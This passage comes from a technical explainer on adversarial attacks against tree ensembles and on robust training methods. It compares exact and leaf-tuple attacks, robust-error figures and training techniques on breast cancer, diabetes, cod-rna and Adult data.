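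Many of the 78 trees may be similar. Andriushchenko and Hein capped each tree's output at ±1 and multiplied it by 0.01 before adding it to the score, so no score could go beyond ±0.78. The weights that set how much each record counts in fitting the next tree therefore stayed between about 0.46 and 2.2. Successive trees probably shared many splits, in which case one change to a record would change the outputs of many trees at once.

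### What 0.3 means in grades

One grade on each of the nine graded features is about 0.11 of the scaled range, so a tolerance of 0.3 is about 2.7 grades. An attacker who must enter whole numbers can therefore move every feature by up to two grades.

The published figures assume an attacker who can enter fractions as well as whole grades. Training software usually places a threshold halfway between two neighbouring grades, so the nearest thresholds are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 grades from a feature's current grade, or 0.056, 0.167, 0.278 and 0.389 on the scaled range. A tolerance of 0.3 is enough to cross the third threshold. For example, a feature graded 1 can rise to 3.7, which the model treats exactly like a 4. With fractions, the attacker can therefore affect the model as much as if every feature could move by three whole grades, which would otherwise require a tolerance of 0.333.

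An attacker limited to whole grades would cause about the same robust error at a tolerance of 0.3 as an attacker making fractional changes at any tolerance between 0.17 and 0.27. That error must be 81.0% or lower. By the same arithmetic, robust error on these data should rise in steps, one of them at 0.278. A test at 0.27 would fall just below that step, so raising the tolerance from 0.27 to 0.3 may change the error more than raising it from 0.3 to 0.38.

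Shifting every feature by two grades is a large change to a medical record. The sixth record in mldata's copy is malignant, and its first eight grades are 8, 10, 10, 8, 7, 10, 9 and 7. Lowering each by two gives 6, 8, 8, 6, 5, 8, 7 and 5. The fourth record, which is benign, also begins 6, 8, 8, but its next five grades are 1, 3, 4, 3 and 7. A pathologist might no longer call the altered case malignant, in which case the changed prediction would be correct.

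This objection probably applies to only a minority of cases. Robust training brings the robust error at the same tolerance below 10%, which would be impossible if the two classes were close together. If a model labels a benign and a malignant record correctly everywhere within 0.3 of each, the two records must differ by more than 0.6 on at least one feature, which is at least six grades on a graded feature. Most of the 81.0% therefore comes from a weakness of the undefended model, not from the data.

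### The identification number among the features

The extra feature in the LIBSVM copy, the sample's identification number, is the first feature, not the last. In mldata's listing, each row has the class label, then a long number such as 1000… or 1002…, then the grades. Its preprocessing note mentions an identifier in column 1 of the original data but does not mention removing it. All three papers with measurements on these data report ten features and 683 records, which matches this copy.

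Only the identifier can change without ever altering the correct diagnosis, so a flipped prediction that depends on it alone is certainly an error. How easily an attacker can cross a split on the identifier depends on how its values are spread. One very large value would stretch the range and squeeze the other records into a narrow band, where a tolerance of 0.3 could reach every threshold. The steps at half grades would also be less distinct, because thresholds on the identifier can lie at many different distances from the records.

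Indirect evidence suggests that undefended models do split on the identification number. Andriushchenko and Hein counted how often their breast cancer models used each feature, and found that the undefended model used texture, concave points, area, radius and compactness much more often than the robust one did. Those names belong to the diagnostic dataset, not to this one. If the researchers attached the diagnostic data's ten property names, which start with radius, to this dataset's ten columns in order, then "radius" is the identification number, and the undefended model relied on it considerably.

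The two datasets are easy to confuse. OpenML's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Original) Data Set* describes its features as coming from a digitized image of a breast mass, in the same words that the UCI Machine Learning Repository uses for the diagnostic data. OpenML's copy and SCI2S's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Original) data set* both leave out the identifiers. The SCI2S copy has 683 records, like the LIBSVM copy, but only nine features. A robustness figure from either copy is not directly comparable with the ones here, even for the same type of model.

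### Average changes and the curve behind them

For an exact attack, the success rate S(ε) at a tolerance ε is the share of records whose smallest flipping change is at most ε, so it never falls as ε grows. Zhang and colleagues plotted S(ε) against ε for covtype, a table for predicting forest type, and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. For breast cancer, they reported the average smallest flipping change instead.

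Chen, Zhang and colleagues reported the same kind of average in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019). The table gives the exact ℓ∞ results from both papers, with each average also converted into grades.

| Model | Measured by | Trees and depth | Test accuracy | Average smallest flipping change | In grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | Chen and colleagues | 1, depth 5 | 94.2% | 0.173 | 1.6 |
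| Boosted trees | Chen and colleagues | 4, depth 6 | 96.4% | 0.201 | 1.8 |
| Boosted trees | Zhang and colleagues | 4, depth 6 | not given | 0.222 | 2.0 |
| Random forest | Chen and colleagues | 60, depth 6 | 99.3% | 0.244 | 2.2 |
| Random forest | Zhang and colleagues | 4, depth 6 | 97.4% | 0.332 | 3.0 |

In both papers the forest has a higher average than the boosted trees, as it does on the diabetes data. The models differ in too many other ways to conclude from this that forests are more robust. Chen and colleagues compared 60 forest trees with four boosted ones. Zhang and colleagues used four of each, but their forest and the one by Chen and colleagues are 0.088 apart, about twice the gap of 0.043 between forest and boosting within the earlier paper. The two forests differ in size and in how much of the data each tree was trained on, and these choices can evidently matter as much as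 the choice between a forest and boosting.

The choice of test records matters too. Zhang and colleagues took their boosted models from the collection Chen and colleagues published, so the two rows for boosted trees probably describe the same model. The average was 0.201 on about 100 correctly classified records and 0.222 on the whole test set. A gap of 0.02 between two models could therefore come from the choice of records alone.

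Even a perfectly controlled average would leave out how the flips are distributed. If every record can be flipped by some change between 0 and 1, the average is the area above the curve:

average smallest flipping change = ∫₀¹ (1 − S(ε)) dε

Very different curves can have similar areas. Suppose half of model A's predictions flip at 0.05 and the other half at 0.55, while all of model B's flip at 0.25. Model A has the higher average, 0.30 against 0.25. At a tolerance of 0.1, an attacker can flip half of A's predictions and none of B's. At 0.3, the attacker can still flip only half of A's, but can flip all of B's. Which model is more robust depends on the tolerance, and the averages don't show this.

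If the four-tree model's mean is 0.201, at most 67% of the records can need a change of 0.3 or more, because a larger share would by itself push the mean above 0.201. At least 33% of the model's predictions must therefore flip within 0.3. The actual share can be much higher, as the larger boosted model's 81.0% shows.

Adding trees had little effect on the average change needed to flip a prediction. Chen and colleagues tested one boosting run on the breast cancer data at different stages, with an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels. The average was 0.215 for the first tree alone and 0.241 for the first ten trees together.

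### The leaf-tuple attack

Zhang and colleagues designed their leaf-tuple attack for ensembles too large for the exact attack. Their attack represents a record as a list of leaves, one for each tree, and searches among these lists instead of feature values.

A small made-up example shows each step. Two features, x1 and x2, have grades from 1 to 10, and the model adds up two trees:

- Tree A has four leaves. A1 covers x1 ≤ 5.5 and x2 ≤ 4.5 and outputs +1. A2 covers x1 ≤ 5.5 and x2 > 4.5 and outputs −1. A3 covers x1 > 5.5 and x2 ≤ 7.5 and outputs −1. A4 covers x1 > 5.5 and x2 > 7.5 and outputs +1.
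- Tree B has two leaves. B1 covers x1 ≤ 7.5 and outputs −0.5. B2 covers x1 > 7.5 and outputs +0.5.

The original record, (3, 5), reaches leaves A2 and B1 and scores −1.5, so the prediction is negative. The attack can start from any record with the opposite prediction, such as (9, 9), which reaches A4 and B2 and scores 1.5.

Some lists are impossible, such as (A1, B2), because A1 requires x1 to be at most 5.5 and B2 requires it to be above 7.5. Zhang and colleagues check this by intersecting the leaves' boxes. A list is valid when the boxes have a common overlap, and for boxes with sides parallel to the axes, it is enough that every pair overlaps. The attack replaces one leaf at a time, and considers only leaves whose boxes overlap the intersection of all the others. Every list it examines therefore describes a real region of the data. From each valid list with the opposite prediction, it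 measures the distance to the nearest point in the overlap:

| Step | Leaves | Score | Nearest record to (3, 5) | ℓ∞ distance in grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A4, B2 | 1.5 | just above (7.5, 7.5) | 4.5 |
| 1 | A4, B1 | 0.5 | just above (5.5, 7.5) | 2.5 |
| 2 | A1, B1 | 0.5 | (3, 4.5) | 0.5 |

In step 1, the only other candidate is A3 with B2, but its score is −0.5, which gives the original class. In step 2, tree A can switch to A1 because A1 and B1 overlap. After that, no single replacement gives a closer record with a positive score, so the search stops at a distance of half a grade, or 0.056 on the scaled range, which here is the true minimum.

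An attack that changes one feature at a time would have stopped after step 1 and reported 2.5 grades, five times the true minimum. From a point just above (5.5, 7.5), lowering x1 alone leads to A2 and lowering x2 alone leads to A3, and both give a negative score. The move from A4 to A1 works because it changes both features together. Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect on the MNIST digits, where changing one feature at a time gave an average ℓ2 change of 0.229, compared with 0.108 for replacing one leaf at a time.

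Two shortcuts keep the search fast. First, the attack only tries new leaves in trees whose edges stop the altered record from moving closer to the original. To get closer, the record must cross an edge of its present box, and each edge belongs to a particular tree. Second, the attack updates the score by subtracting the old leaf's output and adding the new one's, rather than re-evaluating the whole ensemble. On the four-tree breast cancer model, it considered about nine lists per step and stopped after an average of two steps.

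Shared thresholds are a complication for graded data. If three trees all split clump thickness at 4.5, a record that crosses the threshold in one tree must cross it in all three. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow several leaves to change together when the same threshold separates them.

The search can still stop too early, at a list that a combination of replacements would improve but no single replacement would. To reduce this risk, the attack starts from 20 random records, tries up to 300 small random changes when it gets stuck, and keeps the best result. When it stops, no valid combination of the leaves that appear in closer neighbouring lists, of either class, gives a closer record with the opposite prediction. A combination that includes other leaves still could.

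### How much a weak attack can hide

Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with several others on the breast cancer data. The figures are average ℓ∞ changes, and a figure above the exact one overstates the model's robustness.

| Attack | Information it uses | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | the trees | 0.222 | 0.332 |
| Leaf-tuple | the trees | 0.235 | 0.340 |
| Search around training records | the trees and training data | 0.247 | not tested |
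| HopSkipJump | labels | 0.256 | not tested |
| SignOPT | labels | 0.258 | not tested |
| Random search | scores | 0.530 | 0.797 |

The leaf-tuple attack found changes 6% larger than the minimum for the boosted trees and 2% larger for the forest. Random search found changes about 140% larger for both. Random search alone would suggest that the forest withstands an average change of seven grades, when three are enough to flip a prediction. The label-only attacks overestimated the minimum by only about 16%, compared with factors of 8 and 14 on the MNIST digits. With ten features and four trees, there is much less to search, and even looking near training records of the opposite class came within 11% of the minimum.

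The random search is the cube attack, which Andriushchenko and Hein invented. At each step, it picks a random set of features, moves each to one end of its permitted range, and keeps the change if it brings the score closer to the wrong class. In their own experiments on the depth-4 breast cancer model, it reached a robust error of 81.0% at the tolerance of 0.3, the same as the exact figure.

The discrepancy may arise partly because the two papers measured different things. Andriushchenko and Hein fixed the tolerance and counted how many records the attack could flip, and moving features as far as possible is a sensible way to flip them. Zhang and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would flip each record, which an attack that favours maximum changes is less suited to find. The difference in models may also matter, because random search relies on the score changing with partial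 progress, and a sum of four trees changes less often than a sum of 78. Andriushchenko and Hein also reran the attack after each new tree, starting from the previous result, so it had far more than its nominal 20 steps. Neither paper tested these explanations separately.

Knowing the trees does not guarantee a strong attack either. Chen and colleagues tried an early method for single trees that starts from the record's leaf and searches nearby branches for a leaf of another class. On the breast cancer tree, it found an average change of 0.368, more than twice the true minimum of 0.173. Two leaves can be neighbours in the tree's diagram but require very different feature values.

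Researchers don't need an approximate attack for models this small. The exact attack took 0.013 seconds per record on the boosted trees, and the random search 0.23 seconds. The leaf-tuple attack becomes useful on larger models, such as the 300 boosted trees that Zhang and colleagues tested on HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset with 10.5 million training records. There the exact attack took 52 minutes per record and the leaf-tuple attack 0.036 seconds, and both gave an average of 0.004.

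### Diabetes and RNA data

Andriushchenko and Hein ran the same tests on two other datasets with eight features each. The diabetes dataset is used to predict the onset of the disease and has 614 training and 154 test records. The cod-rna dataset is used to recognise non-coding RNA, which does not carry instructions for a protein, and has 59,535 training and 271,617 test records. They used much smaller tolerances, 0.05 for diabetes and 0.025 for cod-rna.

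The depth-4 trees had a robust error of 55.2% on diabetes, but more than a third of that was ordinary error. They misclassified 35 of the 154 records before any attack and 85 after it, so the attacker flipped 50 of 119 correct predictions, or 42%. On cod-rna, only 3.4% of records were misclassified before any attack, but the paper gives two robust errors for what appears to be the same model. Its main results give the exact robust error as 37.6%, while a more detailed comparison gives it as 41.6% and lists 37.6% as the error achieved by the cube attack. The 41.6% figure is probably correct, since the main results seem to have copied the wrong column. It implies that about 40% of correct predictions could be flipped.

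The detailed comparison also varies the depth of the trees. Each cell gives the test error, followed by the exact robust error.

| Dataset and tolerance | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 2.9%, 98.5% | 1.5%, 81.0% | 0.7%, 81.0% | 0.7%, 84.7% |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 24.7%, 54.5% | 22.7%, 44.8% | 22.7%, 55.2% | 22.1%, 83.1% |
| cod-rna, 0.025 | 4.7%, 42.8% | 3.9%, 37.0% | 3.4%, 41.6% | 3.2%, 49.0% |

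On the diabetes data, trees of depth 2 and depth 8 are almost equally accurate, but the deeper ones have nearly twice the robust error. Choosing between them by test error would mean picking the more fragile model. Deeper trees divide the data into smaller boxes, which probably leaves more records close to a threshold. On the breast cancer data, increasing the depth from 2 to 8 makes little difference, possibly because grades allow so few distinct thresholds that extra splits cannot come much closer to a record.

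The robust errors do not show which datasets are more fragile, because the tolerances differ by a factor of up to twelve. For breast cancer, Andriushchenko and Hein used the same tolerance as Chen and colleagues, 0.3. For the other two datasets, they reduced the earlier value of 0.2 so that a robustly trained model could still have a test error close to that of an ordinary one. The tolerances therefore reflect how much change a defence could withstand, not how large a measurement error might be or how much an attacker could falsify.

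The average smallest change that flips a prediction is easier to compare across the datasets. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues found exact averages of 0.201 on breast cancer, 0.047 on diabetes and 0.034 on cod-rna. By that measure, the breast cancer model is the hardest to flip, despite having the highest published robust error. The diabetes result is arguably more worrying in practice. If the patients' ages run from 21 to 81, a tolerance of 0.05 allows a change of three years in age and changes of similar size in the other features, some of which could come from ordinary measurement error.

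## Robust training on the breast cancer data

Robust training reduces the robust error of boosted trees on the breast cancer data from 81.0% to 6.6% at a tolerance of 0.3, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. It changes how the algorithm chooses thresholds and outputs, but the finished model is still an ordinary ensemble, so researchers can measure its robust error with the same exact attack. On several other datasets, robust training improves robustness but reduces ordinary accuracy.

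### Scoring a split by its worst case

An ordinary training algorithm ignores how close records lie to a threshold, as long as they are on the correct side. Chen and colleagues give an example with ten points and two features. Ordinary training picks a split on the second feature because it classifies eight points correctly. But every point lies within the tolerance of the threshold, so an attacker can push those eight across it and reduce the accuracy from 0.8 to 0. A split on the first feature classifies only seven correctly, but its accuracy stays at 0.7 under any attack within the tolerance.

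Robust splitting assumes that an attacker will move records across each candidate threshold in the most damaging way, and picks the split with the best worst-case score. Only records within ε of the threshold on the feature being split can cross it. But m such records can be divided between the two sides in 2ᵐ ways, more than a billion for 30 records, and the algorithm has to repeat the worst-case calculation for every threshold it considers.

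For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues therefore check only four cases and keep the worst:

- No record moves.
- All borderline records go to the right.
- All borderline records go to the left.
- The borderline records on each side swap places.

The four cases can miss the worst case. Suppose a threshold perfectly separates five benign records on the left from five malignant ones on the right, but four records on each side are borderline. Gini impurity, a common score for splits, is the chance that two random draws from the same side have different classes, averaged over both sides and weighted by size. In this example, it is 0 for a perfect split and 0.5 for a useless one.

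| Attacker's moves | Left side | Right side | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 benign | 5 malignant | 0 |
| All borderline records to the right | 1 benign | 4 benign, 5 malignant | 0.44 |
| All borderline records to the left | 5 benign, 4 malignant | 1 malignant | 0.44 |
| Swap | 1 benign, 4 malignant | 4 benign, 1 malignant | 0.32 |
| Real worst case | 1 benign, 1 malignant | 4 benign, 4 malignant | 0.50 |

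The four cases make this split look slightly useful, although an attacker can make it worthless. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* replaces them with a greedy search, which takes the borderline records one at a time and puts each on the side that makes the score worse. In this example, taking the records from left to right, it finds the real worst case. On the breast cancer data, the greedy search found a more damaging arrangement than the four cases did for 99.7% of the 3,047 splits it considered. On ijcnn1, a dataset about misfiring in a physical system, it found a less damaging one for 8.6% of splits.

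For Gini impurity, no search is necessary. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, proved that the split is at its worst when the same share of each class lands on the left:

(L₀ + y) / N₀ = (L₁ + x) / N₁

L₀ and L₁ count the benign and malignant records certain to go left, N₀ and N₁ count all the records of each class at the node, and y and x count the borderline records of each class that the attacker puts on the left. The GROOT algorithm solves this equation directly and rounds to whole records, which takes the same short time however many records are borderline.

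Calculating the exact worst case for every split does not guarantee a robust tree, because a record that is safe at one split may be vulnerable at another. Guo, Teng and colleagues (2022) proved in *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting* that minimising the worst-case Gini impurity amounts to minimising a lower bound on the tree's worst-case squared error, but this bound can fall while the error stays high.

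### Training against an upper bound

Andriushchenko and Hein work with the score of the whole ensemble instead. For stumps, they train against the exact worst case, which they can calculate one feature at a time. When the algorithm adds a stump that splits on clump thickness, the worst cases for all other features stay the same. For each record, the algorithm only has to compare the lowest scores the attacker can reach on each side of the new threshold.

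For a fixed threshold, the total worst-case loss is a convex function of the stump's two outputs, so any local minimum is also a global minimum and a simple iterative search finds the best outputs. The algorithm tries thresholds just outside the tolerance of each training record. If several neighbouring thresholds are equally good, it takes the middle one, which keeps the threshold away from the records.

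For deeper trees, the exact worst case is too expensive, so Andriushchenko and Hein use the bound that adds up each tree's worst output. With a label y of +1 or −1, a record is classified correctly when y·F(x) is positive, and the bound is:

min Σ y·fₜ(x + δ) ≥ Σ min y·fₜ(x + δ)

Both minimums are over the changes δ within the tolerance. On the left, the attacker has to choose one change for all the trees, while on the right they can choose a different change for each tree. This extra freedom cannot raise the total, so if the right-hand side is positive, no allowed change can flip the prediction.

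The bound is loose when the trees' worst cases need incompatible changes. Suppose a positive record has a value of 0.5 for a feature that both trees use, and the tolerance is 0.15. Tree A outputs −1 below 0.4 and +2 otherwise, while tree B outputs −1 from 0.6 upwards and +2 otherwise. The worst outputs sum to −2, so the bound does not rule out a flip. But no value is both below 0.4 and at least 0.6, so the lowest actual score is −1 + 2 = 1, and the record is safe. At a tolerance of 0.05, neither tree's output can change, and the bound is exact. It is also exact whenever no two trees share a feature.

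During training, each record's loss is exp(−B), where B is the bound on its score. If the bound cannot prove a record safe, then B ≤ 0 and the loss is at least 1. The total loss is therefore at least the number of training records an attacker can get misclassified, so reducing it limits how many there can be. Andriushchenko and Hein prune each new tree to ensure that the total loss falls in every round.

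Training this way also makes the bound tighter. For undefended trees of depth 4 on cod-rna, the bound gave a robust error of 47.1%, when the exact figure was 41.6%. For the robust trees, it gave 21.4%, when the exact figure was 21.3%. On breast cancer and diabetes, the bound for the robust trees equalled the exact figure. This is probably because the thresholds end up further from the records, so fewer trees can change their output within the tolerance and fewer of their worst cases conflict. The bound is also much faster to calculate than the exact figure. Checking the whole breast cancer test set took 12 milliseconds with the bound and 5.8 seconds with the integer programme. For the full ten-digit MNIST data, the times were 4.6 seconds and five and a half days.

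### From 111 vulnerable records to nine

Andriushchenko and Hein compared the training methods on boosted trees of depth 4 at a tolerance of 0.3. The last column gives the robust error as a number of test records out of 137.

| Training | Trees | Test error | Robust error | Vulnerable records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78 | 0.7% | 81.0% | 111 |
| Adversarial training | 3 | 0.0% | 27.0% | 37 |
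| Robust splitting | 8 | 0.7% | 13.1% | 18 |
| Per-tree bound | 46 | 0.7% | 6.6% | 9 |

Adversarial training here means boosting with ten steps of the cube attack before each new tree. The resulting 27.0% error is a large improvement but still poor. According to *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, 74.5% of the test records in the usual split belong to the larger class. If Andriushchenko and Hein used that split, a rule that labelled every tumour benign would misclassify 35 records at any tolerance, two fewer than the adversarially trained model.

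Andriushchenko and Hein argue that adversarial training is weaker because it protects only against the changes its attack finds. The loss on those changes is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so adversarial training minimises only that lower bound. Adversarial training often does better than provable methods in neural networks, where the available upper bounds are much looser.

The gap between robust splitting and the per-tree bound is only nine records on this test set, so chance could account for part of it. The comparison also favours the bound a little, because Andriushchenko and Hein searched less finely for the best number of trees with robust splitting. However, the bound gave the lower robust error on all eight two-class datasets they tested.

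Very simple models resist the attack surprisingly well. With robust splitting, the best model made of stumps was a single stump, with a test error of 8.8% and a robust error of 16.8%. Exact training for stumps produced a model of just two, with a test error of 5.1% and a robust error of 10.9%. With only two yes/no questions, this model withstands the attack far better than 78 ordinary trees, but it makes about six more mistakes on unaltered records. Adversarially trained stumps had a robust error of 15.3%, slightly better than robust splitting on this dataset.

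Chen and colleagues found that robust splitting also raised the average size of the smallest change that flips a prediction. For a single tree, it rose from 0.173 to 0.463, or from 1.6 grades to 4.2. For four boosted trees, it rose from 0.201 to 0.406. Test accuracy rose slightly, from 94.2% to 94.8% for the single tree and from 96.4% to 97.8% for the boosted trees. Chen and colleagues suggest that thresholds with few records nearby are also less sensitive to random noise in the training data.

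These averages are close to a ceiling. When every feature runs from 0 to 1, an attacker can move any record to the point with the value 0.5 on every feature without changing any feature by more than 0.5. The model assigns that point to one class, so this move flips every prediction of the other class. No training method can therefore raise the smallest flipping change above 0.5 for both classes at once.

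### Forests and cost-aware training

Cost-aware training lets the user set a separate limit for raising and for lowering each feature. A feature that an attacker can easily increase but hardly decrease gets a wide range upwards and a narrow one downwards. In the breast cancer experiments, however, *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* used the same tolerance of 0.3 for every feature, so they test only the greedy search for the worst case. The exact attack gave these results for random forests:

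| Training | Trees and depth | Test accuracy | Average smallest flipping change | In grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20, depth 4 | 99.3% | 0.238 | 2.1 |
| Robust splitting | 20, depth 4 | 99.3% | 0.349 | 3.1 |
| Greedy worst case | 80, depth 8 | 98.5% | 0.387 | 3.5 |

The first two forests are the same size, so robust splitting probably caused the 47% increase between them. The cause of the further 11% increase is less certain, because the third forest has four times as many trees and twice the depth. The researchers chose each forest's size by its accuracy on validation records rather than matching sizes across the forests.

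For four boosted trees of depth 8, the averages were 0.329 with robust splitting and 0.441 with the greedy search, which is 34% higher. But Chen and colleagues had reported 0.406 for robust splitting with the same number of trees, depth and training tolerance, and the greedy search's average is less than 10% above that.

Robust training made predictions harder to flip for more than 94% of records, but easier for a few. Changes of at most 0.5 were enough to flip every correct prediction by both robust boosted models, while the undefended model's most resistant record needed a change of 0.61.

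### Single trees and later learners

Results for single trees show more clearly how much the identification number in the usual breast cancer file matters. Guo and colleagues used a version with only the nine graded features. They scaled features from −1 to 1, so their tolerance of 0.3 is only 0.15 on the usual scale. With thresholds halfway between grades, an attacker can move each feature by at most one grade, whether or not the attacker is restricted to whole grades.

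An ordinary tree still classified only 25.0% of test records correctly under this attack, so the weakness of ordinary trees does not depend on the identification number, fractional grades or changes so large that a pathologist might change the diagnosis. The six robust methods that Guo and colleagues tested classified between 83.3% and 87.7% of them correctly.

FPRDT, the paper's own method, had the highest figure, but three of the others were within 0.6 percentage points of it. FPRDT counts the training records that an attacker could move into at least one leaf with the wrong class, and it splits a leaf only if doing so lowers that count. A new split doesn't help a record that is already vulnerable through another leaf, so the algorithm chooses splits based on the records it can still protect.

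Vos and Verwer tested single trees on the diagnostic breast cancer data, which has 30 continuous measurements. Small changes make more sense for these than for grades. At a tolerance of 0.1, an ordinary tree of depth 4 classified 34.1% of records correctly under attack. GROOT, robust splitting and TREANT all reached 92.6%, so they probably found much the same splits. TREANT is slower but allows more detailed rules for the attacker.

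Across 14 datasets, GROOT and TREANT did about equally well, and robust splitting with four cases scored about two percentage points lower. GROOT was about a hundred times faster than TREANT. Vos and Verwer (2021) later extended GROOT to random forests.

Improving single trees further may gain little. In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer used integer programming and logic solvers to find the most robust tree of a given size, and concluded that existing fast methods already come close to it. Some newer work, such as *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, aims to make ensembles easier to check. Training on records made by an attack is also still used, as in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, which adds such records equal to 25% of the training set.

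### The accuracy cost on other datasets

The breast cancer data are unusually favourable for robust training because the two classes are far apart. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on cod-rna, robust splitting reduced the accuracy of boosted trees from 96.5% to 88.0%, while the average smallest change needed to flip a prediction rose only from 0.034 to 0.054. Accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.9% on HIGGS and did not change on the full MNIST and Fashion-MNIST image sets.

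Much of this loss of accuracy depends on the tolerance used in training. Chen and colleagues trained the cod-rna model against changes of up to 0.2, about six times the average change needed to flip the undefended model's prediction. Few splits remain useful against an attacker that strong. The cost-aware study trained 30 forests on cod-rna with robust splitting at that tolerance, and the best had a validation accuracy of 79.5%. At a tolerance of 0.03, accuracy rose to 91%.

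Andriushchenko and Hein chose a tolerance of 0.025 for cod-rna. Training with their per-tree bound cut robust error from 41.6% to 21.3% but raised test error from 3.4% to 6.9%. On diabetes, with a tolerance of 0.05, robust error fell from 55.2% to 35.7% and test error rose from 22.7% to 27.3%. Robust splitting gave a higher robust error on diabetes, 40.3%, but a lower test error, 22.1%. Someone who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer robust splitting.

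A model can also become more robust by almost always predicting the same class. On ijcnn1, the smallest change that flips a forest's prediction rose from an average of 0.028 to 0.111 with the greedy method, while accuracy fell from 97.9% to 92.3%. But 90.5% of the test records belong to one class, so a model that always predicted that class would be almost as accurate. The forest's area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it scores a random positive record above a random negative one, was 0.749, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The researchers acknowledge that the forest rarely predicts the positive class.

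### Choosing the tolerance from the data

In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) set the tolerance at the point where about 10% of attacks on an ordinary random forest succeed, whereas most studies pick it by convention or copy it from earlier work. Gerlach et al. wanted changes small enough to escape detection, and cite work in which detectors caught up to 98% of adversarial examples in tabular data.

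Their search for the tolerance works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary forest, after a random search for good settings.
2. Guess a tolerance and use the integer programme to check which test records an attacker can flip within it.
3. Calculate the success rate, 1 − (accuracy under attack ÷ ordinary accuracy).
4. Estimate from the slope of the success rate where it should reach 10%, and try that tolerance next. If this takes too many steps, interpolate between a guess that was too low and one that was too high.
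5. Stop when the success rate is within two percentage points of the target, or when the guesses barely change.

For each record, the program stores the smallest change found so far that flips the prediction, so it does not have to recheck every record at each step.

Gerlach and colleagues used six datasets, none of them on breast cancer. The three small ones are Wine (178 records in three classes), Ionosphere (351 records) and German credit. The others are Adult and two collections from the competition site Kaggle, one for predicting malware infections and one for detecting payment fraud. They limited each of the last three to 10,000 records and made the classes more balanced.

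The resulting tolerances range from 0.00015 for fraud to 0.06 for German credit, a factor of about 400. The tolerance for Adult is 0.0033. If ages run from 17 to 90 and features are scaled to between 0 and 1, that is about three months, too little to change an age recorded in whole years. For the breast cancer data, the rule would give a tolerance well below 0.3. At 0.3, an attacker can flip about 81% of the undefended model's correct predictions.

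The German credit figure is harder to interpret because the coding replaces each category with a number, which puts some categories next to each other arbitrarily. On a feature with ten categories scaled from 0 to 1, neighbours are 0.11 apart, so a change of 0.06 can cross the threshold halfway between them. The attacker can then alter a category by a small amount, as if it were a measurement.

The tolerance also depends on the forest. Gerlach and colleagues varied the depth from 3 to 9 and the number of trees from 5 to 125. Deeper forests had smaller tolerances on the Adult, German credit and fraud data, but there was no clear pattern on Ionosphere. The number of trees made little difference once there were enough of them. Gerlach and colleagues suggest searching with a tenth of the trees at close to full depth, which would make the search between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster, but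 they have not yet tested this as a complete procedure.

### What robust training and checking cost

Gerlach and colleagues then trained eight kinds of model and tuned each for both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. They also tuned the training tolerance, which could differ from the test tolerance. The table shows four of the eight, and each cell gives the median accuracy before and under attack. "Robust boosting" is the method of Andriushchenko and Hein.

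| Dataset | Tolerance | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest | Robust-splitting forest | Robust boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.05 | 97%, 86% | 97%, 86% | 95%, 88% | 94%, 83% |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 92%, 83% | 94%, 92% | 94%, 88% | 92%, 90% |
| German credit | 0.06 | 73%, 70% | 70%, 69% | 74%, 71% | 73%, 72% |
| Adult | 0.0033 | 85%, 84% | 85%, 84% | 85%, 85% | 85%, 85% |
| Malware | 0.007 | 58%, 41% | 59%, 58% | 60%, 57% | 60%, 60% |
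| Fraud | 0.00015 | 77%, 10% | 77%, 76% | 76%, 73% | 78%, 78% |

Robust training makes a very large difference on the fraud data and a large one on the malware data, without reducing accuracy. It adds almost nothing on Adult and German credit, because a well-tuned ordinary forest already withstands changes this small. The German credit figures are also unimpressive because 70% of the applicants are good risks, so a rule that accepted everyone would be right about 70% of the time, with or without an attack.

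The fraud result also casts doubt on the choice of tolerance. An attacker was supposed to flip about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct predictions, but a fall from 77% to 10% means that about 87% flipped. The forest in this experiment had different settings from the one used to find the tolerance, and Gerlach and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. If many records lie extremely close to thresholds, small differences between forests could change the attacker's success rate drastically, and a tolerance based on one forest may be a poor guide to another.

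Two of the other methods did worse. Robust splitting in boosted trees kept only 41% accuracy on the fraud data and 46% on the malware data, and Gerlach and colleagues are unsure why. A forest trained with random noise had the highest ordinary accuracy on the German credit data (78%) but fell to 50% under attack. Random changes rarely resemble the ones an attacker would choose.

Training times differed far more than accuracy. Ordinary forests took less than a second, and GROOT and robust-splitting forests took between 0.15 and about 4 seconds. Robust boosting took from 11 seconds on the Wine dataset to 47 minutes on the fraud dataset. TREANT took between 9 and 48 minutes on the three small datasets and could not finish the larger ones within the 48 hours allowed for training, tuning and checking.

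The order is partly reversed for verification. Here, verification means using the integer programme to check whether the prediction for each test record can be flipped. GROOT and robust-splitting forests took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train. Robust boosting was about 10 times faster to verify than to train, and TREANT was up to 1,000 times faster on Ionosphere. Boosted models were generally about 10 times faster to verify than forests.

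Part of this difference may come from model size, because tuning gave the models different depths and numbers of trees, and verification time rises steeply with both. Verification time matters most during tuning, when the program has to verify every model it tries. Gerlach and colleagues suggest using approximate checks or fewer records at that stage, although the approximate method they tried, the leaf-tuple attack by Zhang and colleagues, gave inconsistent results.

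## Adult income: attackers with rules and budgets

A single tolerance for all features is a poor fit for census records. In tests by Gerlach and colleagues, an ordinary forest lost about one percentage point of accuracy on Adult, but their tolerance let an attacker change age by only about three months. Someone who lies on a form is more likely to invent a job title or add a few hours to their working week.

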